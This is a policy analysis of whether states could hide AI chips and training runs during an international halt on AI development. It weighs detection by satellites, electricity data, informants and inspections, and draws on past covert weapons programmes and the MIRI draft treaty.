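Koopmanschap and Barten start from public records. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to the companies that owned them. It found that five American companies own most of them, which makes tracing easier. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would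 leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

A million chips is about 5% of the stock, more than three times the high end of the Plan A range. Much of the gap is probably because Koopmanschap and Barten use public information, whereas Plan A gives governments the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC. Their bound is also generous, since one state is unlikely to own all the chips whose owners are unknown. But it isn't absurd, because Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China would account for two-thirds of it.

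An inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI's survey of large data centres covered sites with only about 15% of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, because new chips take around three months to go into operation. The other 4 million were in warehouses, on their way to customers or waiting for installation, so a register that covered only working data centres would miss them.

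### What satellites can see

The clearest sign of a data centre from above is its cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary at smaller sites. The next table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
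| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled units, as on hospitals and hotels | somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building that small stands out.

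The limit of 10 MW comes from a test by Joshua Clymer, who wrote software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Those four had between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, so the real limit could be well under 10 MW.

The possible size of a hidden programme also changes as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, which would let a 10 MW site hold ten times as much compute after five years. A halt that ended chip production would stop this growth.

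These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. For a concealed site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. At today's stock, most of the Plan A range is above 100,000. A state may therefore find it easier to obtain the chips than to run them undetected in one place.

### Who can read the meters

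Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall studied the smallest sites that matter under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which have 16 H100s. Such a site draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, about as much as 20 American households, which rules out ordinary homes as locations. Of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, about 943,000 use more than 25 kilowatts on average.

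The daily pattern of power use narrows the search further. Most businesses use much less power at night, while a training run continues around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged over 50 kilowatts, only six had a load as steady as a training site's. If the same share held for all 943,000, around 7,000 would need a closer look. The sample was not representative, but a national model of commercial buildings also produced almost no loads that steady.

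Utilities already look for suspicious electricity use. Sacramento's electricity company gave the police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what 16 H100s need. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at some 4,000 sites at the peak. That is an average of 97 megawatts, enough for about 60,000 H100s with cooling. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers paid for, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

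An 80% reduction still leaves enough power for as many as 12,000 H100s. But BC Hydro was trying to stop all the theft, whereas an inspector under a halt may need to find only one site to prove a breach.

Meter data cannot identify every hidden site, because some legitimate sites constantly use a lot of power. Parshall calculates that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW. On the order of fifty American industrial sites could mask such a load, and inspectors could visit them all. Inspecting smaller sites would in many cases require a similar number of visits to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections the United States already carries out each year.

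These methods work well for a government looking for a company's hidden programme. The US government has legal power over American utilities, about 85% of commercial meters record use at least hourly, and inspectors can get a warrant. A company can't alter the utility's records, and it would have to explain its electricity bill.

A Chinese inspector looking for an American state programme would have none of these advantages. The inspector would depend on the suspect, the US government, for the meter data. The government could remove an entry or close a military base to visitors. Parshall's study covers private developers on the American grid and excludes off-grid power, which a state can produce far more easily than a company can. Koopmanschap and Barten classify power monitoring as needing the utility's cooperation, whereas satellites can be used without anyone's permission. They do not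 model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

National totals of electricity use would not help a foreign inspector much in a country the size of China. The best meters, at the junctions between regional grids, are accurate to about 0.1%. China uses about 1,140 gigawatts on average, and 0.1% of that would run some 700,000 H100s, equal to the high end of the Plan A range at today's stock. Real totals are less exact, since power lines lose a few percent of what they carry.

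The 16-chip limit applies to companies, so a government can hope to find a company's hidden cluster of a few dozen chips. If another government is hiding the chips and withholds its meter data, the search has to rely on satellites, spies and suppliers' records, and the 10,000-chip limit applies.

### Spies, suppliers and inspectors

Scher and Thiergart include spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors among the human sources that could reveal a secret programme. They rate these as highly feasible and ready for use within a year. The evidence for how well they work comes mostly from the history of secret weapons programmes, but a simple calculation shows why staff size matters. Suppose each person who knows about a programme has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of revealing it to a foreign government.

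| People who know | Chance of a leak each year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1% |
| 200 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 78% |

A team the size of DeepSeek's would have about a 10% chance of exposure each year, and one the size of Google's would be very hard to keep secret. Builders, electricians and guards would also know about the programme. If AI did most of the research, the team could shrink to 20 people and leaks would become rare. Automation would therefore weaken detection through leaks, one of the few methods that work without the suspect's permission.

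*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and fill the world with disinformation and noise, which makes human sources more important. It adds that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate. A spy agency's journal is likely to favour human sources, but the argument about noise seems sound, because a satellite image or an intercepted message is weaker evidence if a computer could have faked it.

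*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that suppliers' records could also reveal a site, because a data centre contains many specialised components besides its AI chips. It suggests combining satellite images, including infrared ones, with news reports and social media posts, then inspecting suspicious sites. It also warns that inspectors would struggle with sites that have strong security and with training spread over many small clusters.

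Inspections are most useful once there is a particular building to look at, since no inspectorate could search China's more than nine million square kilometres at random. A treaty that lets inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice makes satellite images and informants more valuable, because other governments learn something whether the visit is allowed or refused.

### Odds over several years

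A hidden programme has to escape notice every year that it runs. Suppose that, each year, satellites have a 5% chance of revealing a particular programme of 100,000 chips, suppliers' records and inspections have a 6% chance, and human sources have a 10% chance. These numbers are invented, as nobody has measured the real ones. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

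1 − (0.95 × 0.94 × 0.90) ≈ 20%

and after *n* years it is about 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The middle column of the table gives the results. The last column assumes that half of all programmes are careless, with a 37% chance of discovery each year, and the other half are very careful, with a 3% chance. The average in the first year is the same.

| Years in operation | Every programme equally easy to find | Half careless, half careful |
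|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 48% | 42% |
| 5 | 66% | 52% |
| 10 | 89% | 63% |

After ten years, inspectors have found nearly all the careless programmes, and the ones that remain are the hardest to find. The cumulative chance of detection therefore rises more slowly than the simple formula predicts. Suppose a government initially puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 30%, then finds nothing in ten years. It should lower that estimate to about 5% on the assumptions in the middle column, but only to 14% on those in the last.

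*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a model from cryptography to make the earlier point that imperfect detection can deter cheating. In the two-state example, deterrence required a 33% chance of detection when the prize for cheating was moderate and 78% when it was larger. On the simple odds, inspectors would reach 33% within two years and 78% within seven. If half the programmes are careful, inspectors would still reach 33% in about two years but would need about 27 years to reach 78%.

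Staff cuts would have a similar effect. If the team shrank from 200 people to 20, the yearly chance of discovery would fall to about 12%, and the chance over ten years to 71%.

The inspectors' chance of finding a hidden programme in time depends on what the programme is trying to do. A programme of 100,000 chips that only had to pass 10²⁷ FLOP would probably finish before they found it. If it needed another ten years of research to build something dangerous, they would have a good chance of stopping it.

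### States much smaller than China

Plan A estimates that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI chips. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, including smuggled chips, so this is about 1% to 14% of its own. The next table assumes that other states could hide the same share of theirs. Europe's total is the earlier estimate based on Europe 2031's forecast. Hiding chips across the continent would require several governments to work together.

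| Total chips (H100-equivalents) | Hidden | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 5 million | 50,000–700,000 | 34 minutes to 8 hours | 24 days to 11 months |
| All of Europe, 1.8 million | 18,000–250,000 | 2 to 22 hours | 2 months to 2.5 years |
| A state with 100,000 | 1,000–14,000 | 29 hours to 17 days | 3 to 46 years |
| A state with 30,000 | 300–4,200 | 4 days to 8 weeks | 11 to 150 years |

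A small state's hidden chips would be of little use under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP without better algorithms, but they would be enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within weeks. Most of these programmes would be too small for satellites to identify reliably.

A smaller state might also hide a larger share than China could, because the absolute numbers are low. A programme of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only 0.02% of the world's stock at the end of 2026. At the low end of the Plan A range, inspectors know where 99.9% of the world's chips are, but the remaining 0.1% would still supply five such programmes. A count accurate enough to reassure the United States about China may therefore be too rough to reassure it about the other states.

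In most other respects a small country is easier to inspect. It has no factories that make AI chips, so foreign companies have sales records for nearly every chip it owns. It has few large data centres, and inspectors could visit them all. Hidden computing would also be easier to detect in national electricity totals, since 0.1% of the United Arab Emirates' average consumption would run only about 12,000 H100s, and 0.1% of Singapore's about 4,000. The country may have only a few hundred AI researchers, and colleagues abroad would notice if many of them stopped publishing or changed jobs at the same time. But foreign intelligence services probably watch China far more closely than they watch Singapore or Canada.

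There are also more small states to watch. Suppose each capable state has a 5% chance of running a covert programme, and inspectors have a 66% chance of finding it within five years. The chance that at least one programme stays hidden is about 3% with two states, 7% with four, 22% with fifteen and 34% with twenty-five. If inspectors found 90% of programmes in the thirteen smaller states, the figure for fifteen states would fall to about 9%. Those thirteen would still account for about two-thirds of that risk, though their programmes would be much smaller.

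## What earlier secret weapons programmes show

The last calculation used two invented numbers, a 5% chance that a capable state runs a covert programme and a 66% chance that inspectors find it within five years. Governments have banned weapons before, and some have broken the bans in secret, so past cases can provide rough figures for both. There are few such cases, though, and some of the records are still closed.

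### How many able states built the bomb

In March 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy (1963), arguing for a ban on nuclear tests in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that if the effort failed, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Later forecasts were also too high. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to follow. Bunk, an American history site, notes that only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea followed, and that South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

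Most of the countries that could have built a bomb never did. The hardest step is making the explosive material, either by enriching uranium or by reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, therefore treat a country as able if it has had at least one plant for either process, however small. They found 241 such plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Ten of those countries built weapons:

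10 / 31 ≈ 32%

That share depends heavily on who counts as able. Sagan (2010) criticises loose claims, such as one by Greenpeace that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within months. Counting only countries that built plants is stricter, but it has the opposite fault, since many governments built a plant because they wanted a bomb. Of the 31 countries, 22 had a military purpose for at least one plant, and 21 built at least one in secret.

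A fairer comparison for AI may be the 69 countries that built a research reactor. They usually did so for science or medicine, much as countries now buy AI chips mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. Ten of the 69, or 14%, acquired nuclear weapons. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts attempts as well as successes. It lists 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme (not the same 31 as in the earlier list), about 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons. If all 17 had research reactors, a quarter of the 69 countries tried to build weapons. A quarter of the fifteen states that probably have 10,000 AI chips today would be about four.

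Those attempts were spread over seven decades, so the yearly rate is low. At the peak in 1987, 22 countries had operating enrichment or reprocessing plants. If that many had had them for all 73 years, the total would be about 1,600 country-years, and 17 launches would be about 1% per country per year, or 5% over five years. This matches the invented figure, though partly by luck. Fewer countries had plants in the early decades, which makes the true rate higher, but several countries launched a programme before they had a plant, which makes it lower.

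These figures also mix countries that had promised not to build the bomb with countries that hadn't. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and nearly every country has joined. Of the members that joined as non-nuclear states, only North Korea has built a weapon, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran did secret nuclear work in breach of their obligations, but none got a bomb.

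The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record among its members, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. That record therefore leaves out some of the states that most wanted nuclear weapons. A halt on AI could look just as successful among its members while the states most likely to cheat stayed outside.

### Why most of them stopped short

The common view, as the political scientist Scott Sagan describes it, is that a state seeks nuclear weapons when it faces a serious military threat that it can't meet in another way. Japan and West Germany faced such threats and had the industry to build a bomb, but they also had American protection. Sagan thought this explanation too simple because domestic politics and prestige also matter.

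The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection from allies that sought nuclear weapons. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant in 1976, under American pressure. Taiwan stopped work under similar pressure in the 1970s and then quietly resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. Both countries would be among the most important to bind in an AI halt, and both still depend on the United States for their defence. Israel had no alliance with Iraq or Syria to use as leverage, and it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

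Cost and trade explain some of the rest. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civil nuclear industry makes a country more able to build a bomb but less likely to, because a parallel weapons programme is easier for others to detect and sanctions would damage a valuable industry. The article adds that these effects exist largely because governments worried about proliferation from the start and acted to prevent it, which would mean that Kennedy's warning helped prevent the spread of weapons it predicted.

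The second reason should apply even more strongly to AI, because a country whose banks, hospitals and software companies all run on imported chips has a lot to lose from an embargo. The first reason is doubtful, since a large AI industry could hide a covert programme.

Some states stopped because being nearly able to build a bomb was useful enough. Fuhrmann and Tkach estimate that states with enrichment or reprocessing plants but no bomb are nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a military dispute. They call the result preliminary, and it is only a correlation, but it gives a government a reason to keep that capability. Under a halt, the equivalent would be a large stock of legal, inspected chips that could be switched to forbidden uses within a day. Holding them wouldn't breach the agreement, but it would make every other member nervous.

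Such restraint can also weaken. Mattiacci and Jones find that the ability to build nuclear weapons makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire them. More states may soon have that ability. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment plants because they fear disruptions to the supply of nuclear fuel. Russia has over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and an American ban on Russian enriched uranium takes effect in 2028.

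### The Soviet biological programme

The closest precedent for a broken halt involves biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then took the lead in creating the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Britain's draft included verification and a ban on weapons research. According to a presentation from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the Americans and Soviets deleted both.

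The Soviet Union had already decided to expand its own programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union aimed to use genetic engineering, then new, to make bacteria and viruses deadlier or resistant to antibiotics. In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo, the country's highest political body, set up an organisation now known as Biopreparat to do the work behind a front of civilian biotechnology.

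*Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that the Soviet germ-weapons organisation Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 people at the defence ministry's own laboratories. Other estimates put Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 to 40,000. Civilian work was never much more than 15% of the activity at any site. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of germ agents.

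Distrust was one reason the Soviet Union broke the ban on germ weapons it had signed. The Americans invited Soviet officials to see their former weapons laboratories. The Soviet health minister came in August 1972, saw buildings much as the army had left them and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet laboratories that the United States was still making germ weapons. American agencies may have encouraged this belief. CISSM describes an operation that fed the Soviets false reports of a continuing secret American programme, though it found no trace of those reports in the Politburo documents available.

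Scientific ambition was another reason for the Soviet biological weapons programme, and it had little to do with the United States. Soviet genetics was decades behind after Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said, according to Zilinskas, that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines but that a weapon would win full support. A scientist who wants more chips during an AI halt might likewise present the research to a defence ministry as weapons work.

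#### What outsiders knew

After 1972, Davis writes, Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets because they thought only nuclear weapons mattered. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and at least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible.

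American intelligence agencies disagreed about how much the accident proved. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Assessment*, from a White House file of March 1980, concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department accepted that germ weapon stocks were involved, but saw too little evidence that the plant was still producing them. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that by 1984 the US government was openly accusing Moscow of keeping an offensive programme. The accusation was correct but had no effect inside the Soviet Union.

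The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main Biopreparat institutes in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a trip to France in 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments protested privately in May 1990. CISSM suggests that they did not want to weaken President Gorbachev. Their experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. In 1992 President Yeltsin of Russia admitted the breach and ordered the programme to end.

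Inspections did not settle the matter, because Russian officials delayed the visits with arguments about rules and definitions until the arrangement collapsed in the mid-1990s. Western experts never got into the main military laboratories. Under President Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

#### Secrets within the government

Most people who worked for Biopreparat were never officially told what it was for. Staff with no clearance were told their institute did civilian research. A second group was told the work was defensive, and only those with a special clearance learned its real purpose. At Vector, the main virus institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

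We can use these numbers to roughly check the earlier leak calculation, which assumed that each person who knows about a programme has a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing it each year. If Vector's ratio held everywhere, about 350 of Biopreparat's 50,000 staff knew the full truth. Over the 15 years from 1974 to 1989, that makes about 5,000 person-years and one major defection, a rate of 1 in 5,000 per person per year. At that rate, a covert AI team of 200 would have a 4% chance of exposure each year instead of 10%. One defection is very weak evidence for a rate, and many scientists without clearance must have guessed the truth. The Soviet Union also rarely let its scientists travel, whereas AI researchers often change employers and countries. Still, the Soviet case is evidently one in which a closed state kept a very large secret for a long time.

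The secrecy extended to the government itself. CISSM says that in 1990 only four people, including Gorbachev, knew everything about the programme, and that the foreign minister had to make special efforts to learn what his own country was doing. Documents kept by a Central Committee official, some of which the National Security Archive has published, record the struggle over what to tell the Americans. Gorbachev's Politburo had planned in 1986 to destroy the stockpiles, yet advanced research went on. Yeltsin later complained that his deputies could not find out what was happening either. A head of government might therefore sign an AI halt in good faith and still preside over a covert programme, so that leader's personal assurance would be weak evidence of compliance.

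### Iraq, South Africa, Syria and Iran

**Iraq** began secret uranium enrichment around 1982, after Israel had bombed its reactor. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites for the United Nations, visited the declared buildings at Iraq's main nuclear centre about twice a year, while weapons work went on in other buildings on the same site. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. A defector described the enrichment machines, and inspectors then chased and photographed the lorries carrying them away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

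Iraq's biological programme was even harder to find. By Iraq's own account it dated from at least 1974, and Davis says it began inside a supposedly civilian trade organisation. Iraq said it had 25 missiles with germ warheads ready by the end of 1990. Inspectors searched for four years after the war before Iraq admitted making weapons. Purchase records helped expose the programme. Inspectors learned that Iraq had ordered tons of growth media, the broth in which bacteria multiply, from a British company, although its hospitals used only 200 kilograms a year (*FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*). Then, in August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the programme, defected to Jordan.

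Iraq is also the best-known false alarm. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, saying that Iraq still had such weapons, but their search teams found no active programmes. A state that has cheated before and obstructs inspectors looks guilty even after it has ended its programme. Under a halt, a mistake like this could start a war or restart the AI race.

**South Africa** approved a nuclear explosives programme in 1974. A Soviet satellite spotted its test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, and foreign pressure made the government call off the test. It built six bombs anyway, began dismantling them in 1989 and disclosed them in 1993. South Africa did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1991, so building the bombs did not violate it. But no outsider proved that they existed before the government admitted it.

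**Syria** started building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001, with North Korean help. American satellites photographed the building, but analysts could not tell what it was because Syria had disguised it with a false roof and walls. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building and bombed it.

**Iran** began working on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 1985. An exiled opposition group revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Iran then built a second plant under a mountain at Fordow. The United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009, after their intelligence services had watched it for some time.

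The table gives the years from the start of the secret work until the public had good proof. Several starting dates are approximate.

| Programme | Began | Public proof | Years hidden | Main source of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1972 | 1989 | 17 | defector |
| Iraqi nuclear | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | defector and inspections after a war |
| Iraqi biological | 1974 | 1995 | 21 | purchase records, inspections and a defector |
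| South African nuclear | 1974 | 1993 | 19 | the government's own announcement |
| Syrian reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | photographs from inside |
| Iranian centrifuges | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | exiled opposition group |
| Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | foreign intelligence |

Half of these programmes stayed hidden for 17 years or more. Together they ran for 92 years before seven discoveries, so the chance of discovery was

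7 / 92 ≈ 8% a year

The earlier calculation used a 20% annual chance of detection. At 8%, the chance of finding a programme is about a third within five years and a little over half within ten.

For a halt with inspections, 8% is probably too pessimistic. Governments often had strong suspicions long before the public had proof. They had them after seven years in the Soviet case and three in the South African one, but they had no right to go and look. The biological convention has no inspectors, and the IAEA at that time mostly visited places that a country had declared. After its failure in Iraq, the IAEA drew up a stricter agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take samples of dust and soil. A government with such a right could have demanded to see the Sverdlovsk plant in 1979.

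How long a programme stayed secret also depended on its type. Fordow and the Syrian reactor, the two found most quickly, were each a single large building whose purpose was obvious once someone had seen inside. Programmes such as Biopreparat, which were spread over many laboratories with civilian work as a cover, stayed secret two or three times as long as the Syrian reactor. A covert AI programme would be more like the reactor if it used one new data centre, and more like Biopreparat if it used some of the computers in each of fifty existing ones.

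### Private suppliers and the states behind them

The programmes described so far belonged to governments, but several of them bought parts from private suppliers. The most successful of these suppliers was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch company involved in uranium enrichment, and in 1975 he took its centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He ran Pakistan's enrichment plant and, from the late 1980s, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

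A. Q. Khan's network used a company in Malaysia to make centrifuge parts, workshops in Turkey to supply electrical equipment, and traders in Dubai to handle the shipping. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. By then the network had been selling nuclear technology for about 16 years.

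Whether this was a private business or a state programme is still in dispute. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without permission. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. But Fuhrmann and Tkach, who count only state-approved help, classify the sales to Iran as help from Pakistan.

The United Nations responded in April 2004 with Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds every member state. States must not help private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against the trade in these weapons, account for and guard dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports. Malaysia had no interest in building a bomb, but a gap in its export laws had helped Libya, and the resolution obliged Malaysia to close it.

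The resolution treats private suppliers much as the argument for counting states does, by making each government answerable for the people and companies on its territory. It also suggests that a halt needs inspectors who suspect the government itself in only a few states, but laws against trading in the forbidden goods in nearly all of them, including the 193 members of the United Nations. The wider requirement is less demanding, since most of those governments have no programme to hide.

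Resolution 1540 does little about a government that is secretly involved. It creates no inspectorate and sets no penalties, and its committee relies mainly on states' own reports. It helps most with governments that are careless or poor, which may be the majority. But a government like Pakistan's can pass the required laws and still pardon the offender.

### How well the comparison fits AI

AI chips are much more common than bomb material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry has a use for plutonium. AI chips are ordinary commercial goods in data centres around the world. They are more like the fermenters and growth media used in the biological weapons programmes. Those also had innocent uses, and the programmes were among the hardest to find.

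Hospitals need only a limited amount of growth media, so an order many times larger than their total needs looks strange to inspectors. Demand for AI chips has no comparable limit. A country that bought ten times as many chips as it had the year before could say that its companies wanted them, and in 2026 that would usually be true. A halt would have to limit how many new chips a country could plausibly need, so that an unusually large order would stand out.

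A trained AI model is also far easier to pass on than a centrifuge. Each new nuclear state has had to build its own plants, even with help. Libya reportedly paid Khan's network about $100 million for designs and parts, and it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme. An AI model is a file. If it has a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, it takes up about a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards. If a covert programme succeeded, a thief or a friendly government could have a copy within a day and would need only enough chips to run it, so one violator could quickly become several.

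The motive to cheat may be stronger too. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads, its generals were not enthusiastic about the new germ weapons, and CISSM concludes that no outsider knows what they planned to do with them. Yet the country sustained a programme of 50,000 people for nearly two decades. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would presumably try harder. But the fear of losing control of AI, which favoured restraint in the two-state game, has no real equivalent in a nuclear programme.

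Building a bomb from nothing usually takes years, so an 8% or 20% chance of discovery each year adds up before the work is finished. A forbidden training run may take only months, which makes the historical rates less reassuring for a halt.

The list of programmes leaves out any that nobody discovered. The US State Department (2025) still reviews China, North Korea, Iran and Russia in its yearly report on compliance with the biological convention. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department says that China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and that nobody ever verified its end. China denies having had one. If two more programmes had each stayed hidden for 30 years, the yearly discovery rate would fall from 8% to 5%.

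The detection rate could also be an underestimate, because a government that catches an ally early may deal with it quietly. American officials learned of South Korea's nuclear programme within about five years, but most of the public heard about it only later. Other programmes may have ended after a private conversation and never become public, and counting them would raise the rate.

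## How proposed agreements choose the states they bind

The treaties against nuclear and biological weapons were open to nearly every state, and those that most wanted the weapons stayed out, left or cheated. Anyone drafting a halt on AI has to decide which governments must join and what to do if one of them refuses. The proposals made since 2025 range from having no member states to including every state.

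A hypothetical refusal by the United Arab Emirates helps to compare the proposals. The country has around 100,000 H100-equivalents, all imported, and enough money to buy many more. Nothing suggests that it would reject a halt its American partners supported, but if it did, its current chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in four hours and 10²⁷ FLOP in five and a half months.

### Two governments decide, everyone joins

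The most detailed proposal is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other nations join later.

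The agreement would give the United States and China more power than other members. At first, they alone form the Executive Council, and they decide whether to admit anyone else. The Council acts only when both agree, and either can veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. Other members may suggest amendments but don't vote on them. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it.

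Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's existing arrangement for nuclear controls. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

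Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, move the chips to declared sites and hand over a register of their locations and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any chip transfer. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would make it harder to pass off diverted chips as scrap. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. A university with 50 H100s might have to send them to a bigger site and use them remotely.

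Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. A French company training a model at this scale in France would therefore need approval from two foreign inspectors, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of model.

The draft also allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country. But the Council has to approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own soil. The checks are therefore strictest for the states with the fewest chips. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each of the two countries gather its own intelligence, and by forbidding members to hide sites from satellites. A veto would also suggest that the country had something to hide. Still, the veto is an odd gap in an agreement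 whose drafters expect the two countries to suspect each other of hiding chips.

#### What happens to outsiders

If the United Arab Emirates stayed out of the agreement, members would refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. In a separate post on non-members, MIRI adds import bans on their AI services, other trade restrictions and sabotage of forbidden research. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for permitted uses, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. MIRI says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and expects most of them to do so because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

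MIRI also argues that an outsider's chips would gradually break down or become obsolete. That is true of the chips, but the outsider would not have accepted the research ban either. If its algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year and it lost one chip in sixteen, its effective computing power would still grow:

1.5 × 15/16 ≈ 1.4 times a year

After five years, the state's 100,000 chips could do as much as about 550,000 chips running today's algorithms. Their total capacity would fall only if algorithms improved by less than about 7% a year, too slowly to offset wear. Refusing to sell more chips to a state that already has many slows it down but doesn't make it harmless.

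Researchers could also escape the draft's research ban by moving to countries that don't have one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. MIRI worries that even a few researchers who moved could give a non-member disproportionate ability, and that a member might hide research in a non-member's territory.

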